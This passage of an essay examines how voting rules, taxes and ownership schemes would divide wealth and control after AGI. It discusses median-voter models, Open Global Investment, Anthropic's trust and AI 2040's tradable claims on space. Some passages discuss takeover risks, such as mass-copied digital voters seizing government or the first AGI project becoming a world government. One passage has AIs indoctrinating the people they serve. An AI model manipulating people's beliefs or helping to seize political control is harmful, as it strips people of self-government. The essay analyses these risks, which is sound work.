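| 3 | 85% | 10.2 | 16% |
| 2 | 90% | 10.1 | 16% |
| 1 | 95% | 9.9 | 16% |

The tax wastes 36 of the original 100 units but makes everyone except the richest person more than twice as rich. The richest person's share falls from 90 percent to about 36 percent. If the five voted again, they would choose a further 20 percent tax, because the median would still be below the mean. Making everyone a thousand times richer beforehand would not change the tax rate, which depends only on the ratio of the median to the mean.

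If votes were weighted by wealth, the richest person would have 90 percent of them and would choose a rate of zero. On the World Inequality Lab's figures, a world vote weighted by wealth would also set the rate at zero, because the deciding voter would be in the richest tenth and own at least 2.8 times the mean. With equal votes, the deciding voter would own at most 0.58 times the mean and choose a rate of at least 42 percent.

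Wealth-weighted votes do not always protect shares, though. If nine people own 9 units each and a tenth person owns 19, the nine have 81 percent of the votes and choose a 10 percent tax.

### Why real majorities take less

Real democracies redistribute much less than this model predicts. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) used data on 184 countries from 1960 to 2010 to see what changed when a country became democratic. In the long run, tax revenue as a fraction of GDP rose by about 16 percent, but inequality did not consistently fall. Poor data may partly explain the inequality result.

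Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, found little evidence that American states redistributed more as incomes became more unequal between 1979 and 1991. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, note that researchers who test the prediction that greater inequality leads to more redistribution often reject it.

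The prediction that more inequality brings more redistribution does not strictly follow from the model. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two societies, each with three groups of equal size. Incomes are 2, 3 and 7 in the first and 0, 4 and 8 in the second, which is more unequal. Both have a mean income of 4, but only the first has a median below the mean, so in the simplified model voters in the first would choose a tax of 25 percent and voters in the second would choose none. This exception cannot explain why voters leave large fortunes alone, because median wealth is far below the mean almost everywhere.

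Voters have even rejected taxes that hardly any of them would have paid. In November 2025, 78 percent of Swiss voters rejected a 50 percent tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that 71 percent had rejected a milder inheritance tax in 2015. A year after the 2025 vote, Californians rejected a one-time tax of 5 percent on billionaires' wealth, by 52.9 to 47.1 percent in the count reported by Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). The tax would have affected about 200 billionaires, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026), and nearly 11 million people voted on it.

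Money probably had some influence in California, where the main opposition group raised $333 million, mostly from billionaires. But voters also had their own reasons to hesitate.

One reason was the fear that rich people would leave. Bloomberg's *Swiss Reject Millionaire Inheritance Tax Fearing Exodus of Rich* (2025) reports that wealthy entrepreneurs had threatened to leave, and California's governor made a similar argument. In the simplified model, taxes waste more when capital can move easily. If every tax rate wasted four times as much, the five voters would choose a rate of 21 percent instead of 85 percent, and the richest person would keep about 81 percent of the total. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found capital flight limited redistribution in Sweden in 1992, in new Latin American democracies and in South Africa after apartheid.

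The fear was less clearly justified in California. The tax covered anyone who lived there on 1 January 2026, so people could not have avoided it by leaving later. The state's official analysts expected it to raise tens of billions of dollars, against a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax. However, Newsweek says economists disagreed sharply about the overall effect. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* points out that nine European countries have repealed their wealth taxes, partly because the taxes were expensive to administer.

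People who hope to get rich may also favour a lower tax, if they expect it to last long enough to apply to them once they are rich. Suppose the person who owns 3 units thinks they have a 10 percent chance of owning 90 by the time the tax applies. They expect to own 11.7 units on average, so their favourite rate falls from 85 to about 42 percent.

Constitutions can prevent voters from deciding on redistribution at all. Some scholars think that Chile's military government designed its constitution partly to limit redistribution after democracy returned. Such limits are weaker where a majority can change them. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026) describes the Californian tax as both a constitutional amendment and a statute, so the same vote could have changed the constitution to allow the tax. A week after the election, a separate measure to ban all wealth taxes could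 still have passed.

Elections also decide more than a single tax rate. A poor Catholic may vote for a Catholic party that opposes redistribution, and a middle-class majority may tax both rich and poor for its own benefit. In the five-person example, the richest person needs only two more votes to defeat the tax. The holders of 4 and 3 units would together gain less than 14 units from the tax, so the richest person could offer them 14 to vote against it and still keep 76.

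### Which restraints would outlast wages

If AGI did nearly all the work, some of these restraints would weaken. Meltzer and Richard's voters limit redistribution because taxes discourage other people from working. A machine does not work less when its owner pays more tax, although the owner may build fewer machines. Poor people could no longer hope to get rich through a better job. If everyone's share of resources stayed fixed, any hope of rising another way would be false by definition.

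Today's voters can also pay for pensions and benefits by taxing wages. Meltzer and Richard observe that a retired person who owns a lot of property has reason to support taxes on wages and oppose taxes on income from property. Without wages, that combination would no longer be possible. People who owned almost nothing would depend on payments funded by taxes on property, and they seem very unlikely to vote against those payments.

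Capital flight would probably limit any single country's taxes more than it does now, since robot factories would not have to stay near skilled workers. But owners could not avoid a tax by moving if every government collected the same one or if one government ruled the world, and they could not move land at all.

Religious and national loyalties would presumably survive the end of wages. Voters might also lose interest in redistribution if growth made even a tiny share enough for a comfortable life. They would then have good reason not to fight over consumption, but those who cared about the long-run future would have more reason to keep seeking redistribution, because their influence over that future would still depend on their share.

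Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable, because people could build AIs committed to enforcing a constitution and copy them exactly. If that constitution protected existing property, resource shares might stay fixed for as long as the AIs lasted, however people voted. Citizens would still govern themselves in other matters, but they could no longer decide resource shares, which Buchanan thought a society had to settle by vote before it could leave anything to the market.

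### Votes that can be copied

Equal votes face a more basic difficulty if some of the voters are software. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses machine minds that have experiences and desires and matter morally for their own sake. If such minds had the vote, anyone with enough hardware could make more voters. A million of them, doubling every month, would outnumber 8 billion people after 13 months. Under ordinary democratic principles, they would then control the government, including welfare payments and the property system.

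Copying could also change who owns what. Suppose the person who owns 1 unit in the five-person example makes six copies, each with a vote and no property. The median of the eleven voters now owns nothing and chooses a tax of 100 percent. Half the wealth is wasted, and the rest is divided equally among the eleven. The original person and the six copies together receive seven of the eleven payments, or 64 percent of what is left.

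Equal payments would be at risk even if the copies could not vote. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, a fast-growing population of digital minds with an equal right to a basic income could soon exhaust the budget. The payment would then have to fall below what a human needs to live, towards the much smaller amount needed to keep a digital mind running.

Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if humans could reproduce this way. If anyone could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births, for instance through quotas or by making parents put up enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions might make them share one vote with their duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue that rules acceptable for humans in these cases may also be acceptable for digital minds.

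In later work, Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They think regulation would require society to be able to monitor even privately owned computers that could house such minds, which would be intrusive.

The earlier paper also suggests creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold protections for humans. This majority would decline to redistribute because its makers designed it that way. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may be wrong to engineer people's consent, but reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. That is a fair defence of shaping what such minds want, but a poor reason to count their votes as independent support for the arrangement, since the result would mostly reflect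 what the designers wanted.

### Fixed votes for countries

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the same problem for countries. If AI improved quickly enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. It would have to decide whom its AIs obeyed, and the most obvious choice would be its own governing board. Those AIs might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy and disarm every other military power, so the board's voting rules could matter more than any national constitution.

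Forethought thinks this possibility strengthens the case for a project run by a coalition of democratic countries, in which each country has a fixed number of votes and larger countries have more. If each country had one vote, people in each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power as Americans. Giving every person one vote would let whichever country increased its population fastest seize power. It could do so with digital citizens, or with biological ones if it had artificial wombs and robots to raise the children.

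Forethought admits that votes which start in proportion to population and then stay fixed could eventually become very disproportionate. Suppose one country has 300 million people and 75 votes, and another has 100 million people and 25 votes. If the second grows to 900 million while the first stays the same size, each person in the first will have nine times the voting power of each person in the second.

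The plan would limit this problem by making the arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. But if votes in the renegotiation depended on population at that time, every country would have a reason to increase its population as fast as possible beforehand. If votes followed the old weights, the countries that benefited from those weights could refuse to change them.

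Forethought defends weighted votes mainly as a way to represent people fairly, not to reflect wealth. It also argues that weighted votes would make the project easier for the United States to accept. This second argument relies on bargaining power, and a rich country could just as well use it to demand votes in proportion to its economy.

### Whether copying supports weighting by property

Property weighting has an advantage when voters can copy themselves. If someone divides their wealth among a hundred copies, the copies together have as many votes as the original did, so copying gains no votes. But copying also gains no votes if new copies can't vote or have to share their creator's vote, and neither of these rules gives anyone extra votes for being rich.

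Copied votes are also dangerous partly because of wealth. Shulman and Bostrom worry about contests that depend on who can afford the most "voting-clones". If every copy costs the same, the number of votes a person can buy is proportional to their wealth. If the five people in the example spent everything they owned on copies at 1 unit each, they would add 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes. Equal votes with unlimited copying would therefore become property-weighted votes, except that people would also have to pay for the copies. Property weighting is therefore not a sensible remedy for someone who objects that money would decide elections.

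A fixed list of voters with one vote each is closer to what the argument supports. It satisfies May's anonymity condition, which does not determine who should be on the list.

A permanently closed list of voters would exclude every child born after it closed. Children could instead inherit their parents' votes, but then an only child of two voters would get two votes, while each of four siblings would get half a vote. Votes would start out equal and gradually become another form of inherited property. A limit on how quickly any person or country could add voters would be better, since it would leave room for ordinary births and stop anyone from creating a majority in a year.

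Any such limit would still deny some digital minds a full vote, even if they had the same moral status as the people with one. Bostrom and Shulman accept that how a mind came into existence should not affect its moral status, but they think there could be overriding practical reasons to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. The arguments from equal standing and self-protection count against denying these minds a say, and any mind denied one would need strong legal rights instead. Property weighting would treat them no better, because a newly made mind owns only what someone gives it.

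A fixed list of voters would not protect unequal resource shares either. Even if the five original voters barred every copy from voting, they would still choose a tax of 85 percent.

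## Proposals for dividing ownership and control of advanced AI

Owning part of an AI company does not always bring control over what it does, and most current proposals for advanced AI treat ownership and control separately. A plan might pay everyone an income from AI while a few people run it, or give people votes over AI that they don't own. If people can sell what they receive, shares that start equal may not stay equal.

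### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy. Shareholders would receive the profits and could sell their shares. The government of the company's home country, probably the United States, would share control with them and could block dangerous products or stop development until the company met safety standards. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", though he wants wider ownership and stronger protection for owners.

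His main reason is that property law already exists and people know how it works, whereas an international AGI project would have to build new institutions, perhaps in a hurry. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to defend the company against seizure. A rival government that owned part of the leading AGI company might be a little less inclined to race against it or sabotage it.

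People too poor to buy shares would depend on others to buy shares for them. Bostrom suggests that governments, religious organisations, charities or sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) could do this and let their members decide democratically how to use the votes. Members would then have an equal say within a fund, but the fund's voting power would still depend on how much it owned. If 100 million people put in $10 each, their fund would have as many votes as one investor who put in $1 billion.

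Even among investors, votes might not be proportional to shares. Bostrom imagines three classes of share with equal claims on profits but 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class. The company might restrict the other two to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, and give some of the 1,000-vote shares to its founders. He offers these numbers as an illustration and hopes that both profits and votes would be spread widely. But if one share in every thousand carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, the owners of a thousandth of the company would outvote everyone else by 1,000 to 999.

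To reassure investors, the host government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom also suggests ways to make these promises harder to break. The company could put data centres in several countries, and foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys that let them halt its American data centres if enough of them agreed that the United States had broken its promises.

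He thinks property law would protect foreigners better than a treaty, because Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the nuclear technology the two countries had developed together, despite wartime agreements between Roosevelt and Churchill. The US Constitution, by contrast, requires the government to compensate people whose property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue. But American courts rarely treat an ordinary tax as a taking, so investors would still have to rely on the pledge about taxes.

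That pledge would also restrict voters. Bostrom says that tax rates close to 100 percent would be incompatible with his model, but that an extra 10 percent on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion would be acceptable. He gives no exact limit, so it is unclear whether the 85 percent wealth tax that a majority chose in the five-person example would count as confiscatory. Whoever interpreted the pledge would decide how far voters could redistribute the gains from AGI.

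### What the Gini comparison leaves out

Bostrom argues that his model would be less unequal than a national project in which the US government owned AGI. He puts the Gini coefficient of world stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, and that of a US project at 0.96.

The second number follows from how economists calculate the Gini. They line people up from poorest to richest and draw a curve showing what fraction of the total the poorest 10 percent own, the poorest 20 percent, and so on. If the area under this curve is *B*, the Gini is 1 − 2*B*. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's people. If they owned the project equally and nobody else owned any, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8 percent of people and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it would be a triangle with base 0.042 and height 1, so *B* = 0.021 and the Gini is 0.958.

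If a project's members own it equally, its Gini is therefore one minus their share of the world's population. A project that included 8 to 10 percent of the world's people, roughly the combined population of the United States and the European Union, would match Bostrom's figure for stocks. China has about 17 percent of the world's people, so a Chinese national project with equal shares would have a Gini of about 0.83 and look much more equal than open investment, though few people outside China would feel better represented by it.

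Bostrom gets his rough figure for stocks by taking a 2022 estimate of 0.889 for world wealth and raising it, because stocks are more concentrated than other assets. The comparison is still a useful reply to anyone who assumes that a government project would include everyone. He also points out that Americans might not control their own project equally. Very few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president.

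However, the Gini can be badly misleading as a measure of control. Suppose ten people vote on a company's decisions by simple majority. If one has 51 percent of the votes and the other nine split the rest equally, the Gini is 0.41. If five people have 20 percent each and five have nothing, the Gini is 0.5. The first company is more equal by this measure, even though one person decides everything. In the second, any three of the five voters can pass a proposal, though the other five people have no say.

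A Gini coefficient for stock ownership also ignores differences in votes per share, and it attributes influence to people who have delegated it to somebody else. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies, mostly on behalf of people who own index funds. Bostrom compares this to representative democracy, in which voters also delegate their power. But savers usually choose a fund for its cost and returns, not its views on corporate policy, and the fund loses more money when a rich client leaves than when a poor one does.

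Bostrom argues that taxes would make his model even more equal, since governments would tax the profits and spend the money on their citizens. But he says that most of the tax would go to the country where the company was incorporated. If the US government shared its revenue equally among Americans, the distribution of that money would have a Gini coefficient of 0.96, the same as under the national project. People elsewhere who owned no shares would benefit only from taxes collected by their own governments, from foreign aid, or from lower prices if several AGI companies competed.

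### Objections to Open Global Investment

Wei Dai objects that Bostrom's model would legitimise giving huge fortunes, or extra influence over the universe, to founders and early investors who, in Dai's view, had made the world more dangerous. Dai declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid contributing to existential risk. By August 2025 Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Dai, who had doubted the strategy-stealing assumption, sees the refusal to invest as a counterexample to it, because people cannot copy a profitable strategy that they think is wrong.

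Bostrom replies that financial rewards in a capitalist economy are only loosely connected to whether someone has made catastrophe more or less likely. He also argues for a presumption against confiscating what people earned under existing rules. He would rather express disapproval by giving people less moral praise, and notes that governments could still raise taxes on very large gains.

This is a reasonable defence of letting early investors keep their profits, but a weaker one of giving them control. A government could leave their income alone but bar them from holding shares with 1,000 votes each. One commenter wanted to go further and massively dilute or redistribute existing holdings so that a few early shareholders could not dominate the voting.

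Another commenter worried that the people inside a company who build a superintelligence might make it favour them over everybody else, including the other shareholders. Bostrom answers that government officials also abuse their positions. He adds that his model allows two vetoes, while a government project allows only one, because the company can decide not to build or release a dangerous system and the government can also forbid it.

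Two vetoes help only if their holders are independent of each other. Bostrom expects that ordinary regulation could not keep up with very fast progress in AI, which might require government representatives inside the company or a formal partnership. Officials would then learn about dangers sooner, but they might also come to share the company's aims. Because the US government would hold the second veto, most of the world's people could influence its use only through diplomacy.

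### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 shows how far control can diverge from ownership. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that public shareholders get almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

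The founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes, so where a simple majority decides, it has a Banzhaf index of 1 and every other shareholder has an index of zero. Even an investor who bought all the other voting shares could not pass anything without the founders. Outside investors can own a large part of Anthropic, receive a large part of its profits and sell their shares, but those shares don't give them or a buyer control.

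The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and can do so while keeping the 50.1 percent vote. This goes against the usual argument for one share, one vote, because a founder with a smaller stake loses less when a bad decision lowers the company's value. But a founder with less money in the company may also find it easier to delay a profitable but dangerous product.

The trust takes this reasoning further, because trustees who own no stock have no direct financial reason to favour profit over safety. Anthropic's arrangement makes influence depend less on property, but does not make it equal, because the outsiders whom the company's mistakes could hurt do not elect the trustees or the founders.

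It also shows that keeping everyone's property share fixed would not keep control fixed. The founders lose their special vote once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Control over many decisions could then pass to other shareholders without anyone buying or selling a share. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

### Tradable claims on space in AI 2040

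The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The project offers its main plan, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

On Earth, Plan A would pay people a "citizen's dividend" tied to the world's computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the payment would rise from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. A high income would not bring a matching share of control. Once people were confident that AIs were aligned, around 2040, governments would give the AIs final say over nuclear weapons and other basic means of power. Human leaders would still make everyday policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup.

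The plan covers the rest of the universe in an epilogue and a supplement. Astral Codex Ten explains that the team kept this material out of the main text because they worried that discussing which kind of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes the epilogue's design as distributing claims on space broadly and then letting people sell them freely, including for assets on Earth. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, turning wealth from before AGI into permanent ownership of much of space. The rest become a permanent underclass, although they are rich by 2026 standards.

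How much the rich would buy depends on how valuable space is compared with everything on Earth. Suppose the five people in the tax example, who own 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1 percent of Earth's assets, each receive a fifth of space. They trade at market prices, and all want to keep the same fraction *s* of their total wealth in space. Space must then make up a fraction *s* of all wealth, and each person's share of space after trading is

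(1 − *s*) × share of Earth's assets + *s* × 1/5

| Space as a fraction of all wealth | Richest person's share of space | Poorest person's share of space |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 3% |
| 50% | 55% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 27% | 18% |

The richest person buys most of space if it is worth little compared with Earth, as the epilogue's critic fears, but if space is worth nine times as much as Earth, even someone who owns nearly everything on Earth cannot afford much more of it. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* similarly doubted that Earth would have enough money to persuade more than a small minority to sell their part of the universe, and thought that even people who cared only mildly about their part would probably keep it.

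The sales in this example do not make anyone poorer, because people receive Earth assets worth as much as the claims they give up. The formula also gives each person's share of total wealth, so the richest person's share falls from 90 percent to 83, 55 or 27 percent. Equal claims therefore reduce inequality even if people can sell them, and reduce it a lot if space is valuable, but free sale does not keep the division of space equal.

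That matters to anyone who cares more about controlling the long-run future than about wealth today. Real sellers might also do worse than the five people in the example, either because they don't know what a galaxy is worth or because they need money so urgently that they accept a low price.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* compares the design to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares of state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. The comparison is partly right. In 1992 Russia began giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares, and many sold them for very little or put them into funds that failed.

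But selling vouchers was only one way control became concentrated. Privatisation rules also let managers and workers buy majority stakes in their own firms on favourable terms, which often left the managers in charge. Some of the best-known fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995, in which well-connected bankers lent money to the government and ended up with large stakes in oil and metal companies at low prices. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped either. The Russian case suggests that if some claims to space are distributed equally, it will matter who gets the rest, as well as whether people can sell their equal shares.

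### Unsellable shares and later rounds

The epilogue's critic suggests giving each person a share of space that they can never sell, use as security for a loan, or lease for a thousand years. The law already treats some property this way. People in most countries cannot sell their organs, and Americans cannot transfer their right to future Social Security payments. The supplement to Plan A considers a waiting period before people can sell, but describes even that as somewhat paternalistic.

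One reason for a ban is that the amount of space people own may determine how long they live. Superintelligence might let people live for as long as they had energy to run their minds, and a thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one. Someone with one galaxy would then live about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand. A bigger house adds little to the life of someone who already has a large one, but extra years may not lose their value so quickly. This is a serious objection to the idea that fixed shares are harmless once everybody is rich, although it depends on people wanting to live that long.

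The ban would prevent trades that both sides wanted. Someone with no interest in distant galaxies might prefer to trade their share for a better life on Earth, or to help a relative or a cause. The critic replies that we already stop people from selling themselves into slavery, however willing they are. That comparison is persuasive for the part of a share that a person needs to live on, but much less so for stars the owner will never use. A compromise would make part of each share unsellable and let people trade the rest. If half of each person's fifth were unsellable, the poorest of the five would always keep at least 10 percent of space.

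The owner of an unsellable share could still have robots mine it and send the output home, or sell the output to someone else. But a contract to deliver everything a galaxy produces for the next million years would effectively be a sale of the galaxy, so the ban would also have to limit how far ahead owners could sell output. It would have to cover inheritance too, because inherited shares would gradually become unequal, as inherited votes would.

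The other suggestion is to distribute only some of space at the start. A first round might cover everything within 1,000 light-years, and later rounds would each divide the next 1,000-light-year shell through a competition or civic process. The supplement to Plan A considers a similar schedule that would distribute 10 percent of resources immediately, 10 percent after a century, 10 percent after a millennium, and so on. Later generations could then correct mistakes in the first round, and early buyers could not buy claims that did not exist yet.

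A commenter objected that people could break this system by cloning themselves before each round, and proposed counting all of a person's clones as one person. That would help with exact copies, but a child or a new AI secretly designed to share someone's goals would be harder to detect. People who won a large share in the first round might also use it to gain an advantage in the second, so the rules would need to limit that.

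Uncertainty about later rounds might change how people behave before AGI arrives. If they expect to keep whatever they hold when it arrives, they have a reason to take reckless risks and to oppose safety measures that delay their gains. The supplement acknowledges this danger when people expect resources to follow bargaining power. The epilogue would give 10 percent of resources to people who had behaved altruistically, but the critic doubts that this would help much, because many people would rather build up wealth than be good and hope for a prize. Some would also learn to look altruistic. An equal share for everyone would more reliably reduce the incentive to rush, because nobody could increase their share by getting rich first.

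### From philanthropy to universal basic capital

In June 2026, Trammell and Ho discussed familiar ways to share the income from AI, ordered from least to most citizen control: philanthropy and basic income, then sovereign wealth funds, then universal basic capital, in which each person owns income-producing assets directly.

| Arrangement | Who controls the capital | What a citizen could sell |
|---|---|---|
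| Philanthropy | Rich owners | Nothing until a gift arrives |
| Basic income | Private owners, subject to tax | What they buy with the payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, with some influence from voters | Usually nothing |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen, for their own assets | The assets, unless the law forbids it |

Philanthropy might be enough to make everyone rich. Bostrom calculates that if one person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave one away, every living human could have about ten solar systems. But the recipients would have no right to the gift and no influence over the other 999 galaxies. Bostrom is unsure whether people who are generous today would stay generous after such a profound change.

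A basic income gives people a legal claim to money and the freedom to spend it as they choose. It does not give them a say in what the owners do with the machines, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could reduce the payments or attach conditions to them. Plan A's dividend would be enormous, but its recipients would depend on the same kind of legal claim.

In a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can vote them. If elections work, rich and poor citizens have a form of equal influence over the fund, because their votes for the government that runs it count equally. The fund also puts a lot of capital under the control of a few officials, which would make a coup or a rigged election more rewarding.

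Universal basic capital would give people some control that the government could not immediately take away. Influence in the market would be property-weighted, but people would own roughly equal amounts, as in Dworkin's auction. This proposal ranks highest if control means making one's own decisions about one's own assets. It is less clearly the best way for citizens to control a large AI company together, because someone with a few shares among billions has little reason to study the company's plans or vote on them. A well-organised public fund might influence the company more.

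The type of share also matters. If a government gave every citizen the same number of ordinary shares in a company where founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes, citizens would receive income but no control. The shares would work much like a basic income, except that citizens could sell them. Universal basic capital also needs a way to include people born later. If the government gave out shares only once, these people would have to rely on inheritance. To give shares to every new child, it would have to keep buying or taxing assets.

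### Markets for resources and votes for shared rules

These proposals suggest that a market could decide who uses resources that people can divide and use separately, while equal votes could decide the rules that bind everyone. For example, two people can build different things on separate planets, but they must live under the same rule about whether anyone may build a weapon capable of destroying both planets. This arrangement would build on Buchanan's view that a society should vote on which matters to leave to the market.

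Bostrom's model already has something like this division. Shareholders would influence what an AGI company made, and the host government would set safety rules. But that government's voters would be 4.2 percent of the people the rules affected. Equal votes would decide worldwide rules only if the electorate included the rest of the world, or at least governments that represented it.

Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that built a global satellite network, used both weighted and equal voting. In one body, members' voting power generally depended on how much they invested in the system and used it, while another body gave each country one vote. An AGI organisation could leave commercial decisions to the first kind of body and safety rules to the second. That would stop rich countries from outvoting poorer ones on safety, but giving each country one vote would favour people in small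 countries.

Under *AI 2040 Plan A*, people could do as they liked with their own part of space, subject to universal rules such as a ban on slavery and torture. One commenter still objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. Another defended the arrangement as liberalism, comparing it to the religious toleration that replaced many wars. The plan could also give people a right to leave, so that nobody had to stay in a community just because its founder owned the planet.

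A right to leave would not help someone whom an AI had trained from birth never to want to leave. One commenter expected believers to tell their AIs to keep them faithful, and others to do the same to prove their loyalty. The reply was that beliefs usually change over thousands of years, and that a global rule might prevent people from committing themselves forever without knowing what they were giving up. But no AIs were working to preserve past beliefs, so history may be a poor guide. A rule against permanent indoctrination would also take power from owners, and people would disagree about where education ends and indoctrination begins.

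Even the ban on torture needs interpretation, because people would have to decide which minds can suffer and what suffering is. Plan A's supplement suggests that advanced AI might need considerable reflection to work out the exact limits. One of the plan's authors defended mostly leaving such questions to AIs by that stage, but admitted that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very hard. Leaving these questions to AIs would give people with equal votes less to decide, unless they voted on the AIs' proposals.

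People would disagree about where private choices end and shared rules begin. A majority could call the division of resources a shared matter and vote to tax large owners heavily, while owners could call everything they did private, including how they treated digital minds. A constitution could limit both claims, but somebody would have to write and interpret it. If wealth determined who did, property weighting would return to the questions that equal votes were supposed to settle.

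Distance would make shared rules hard to enforce in other star systems. Light from the nearest other star takes more than four years to reach Earth, so a government on Earth would learn of an abuse there more than four years after it began, and its response would take at least as long to arrive. Settlers would need to bring courts, inspectors or AIs willing to enforce the rules against the local owner. These enforcers would be powerful, and the people who chose their instructions might have more influence than any landowner.

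The order of these decisions also matters. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that countries or companies could use a temporary technological lead to grab unowned resources in the solar system. It favours delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Delay would leave time to agree on shared rules before anyone had a large claim to defend. Once people have paid for a galaxy under one set of rules, they will want compensation for any change that lowers its value, and the largest owners will have the most to spend on opposing such changes.
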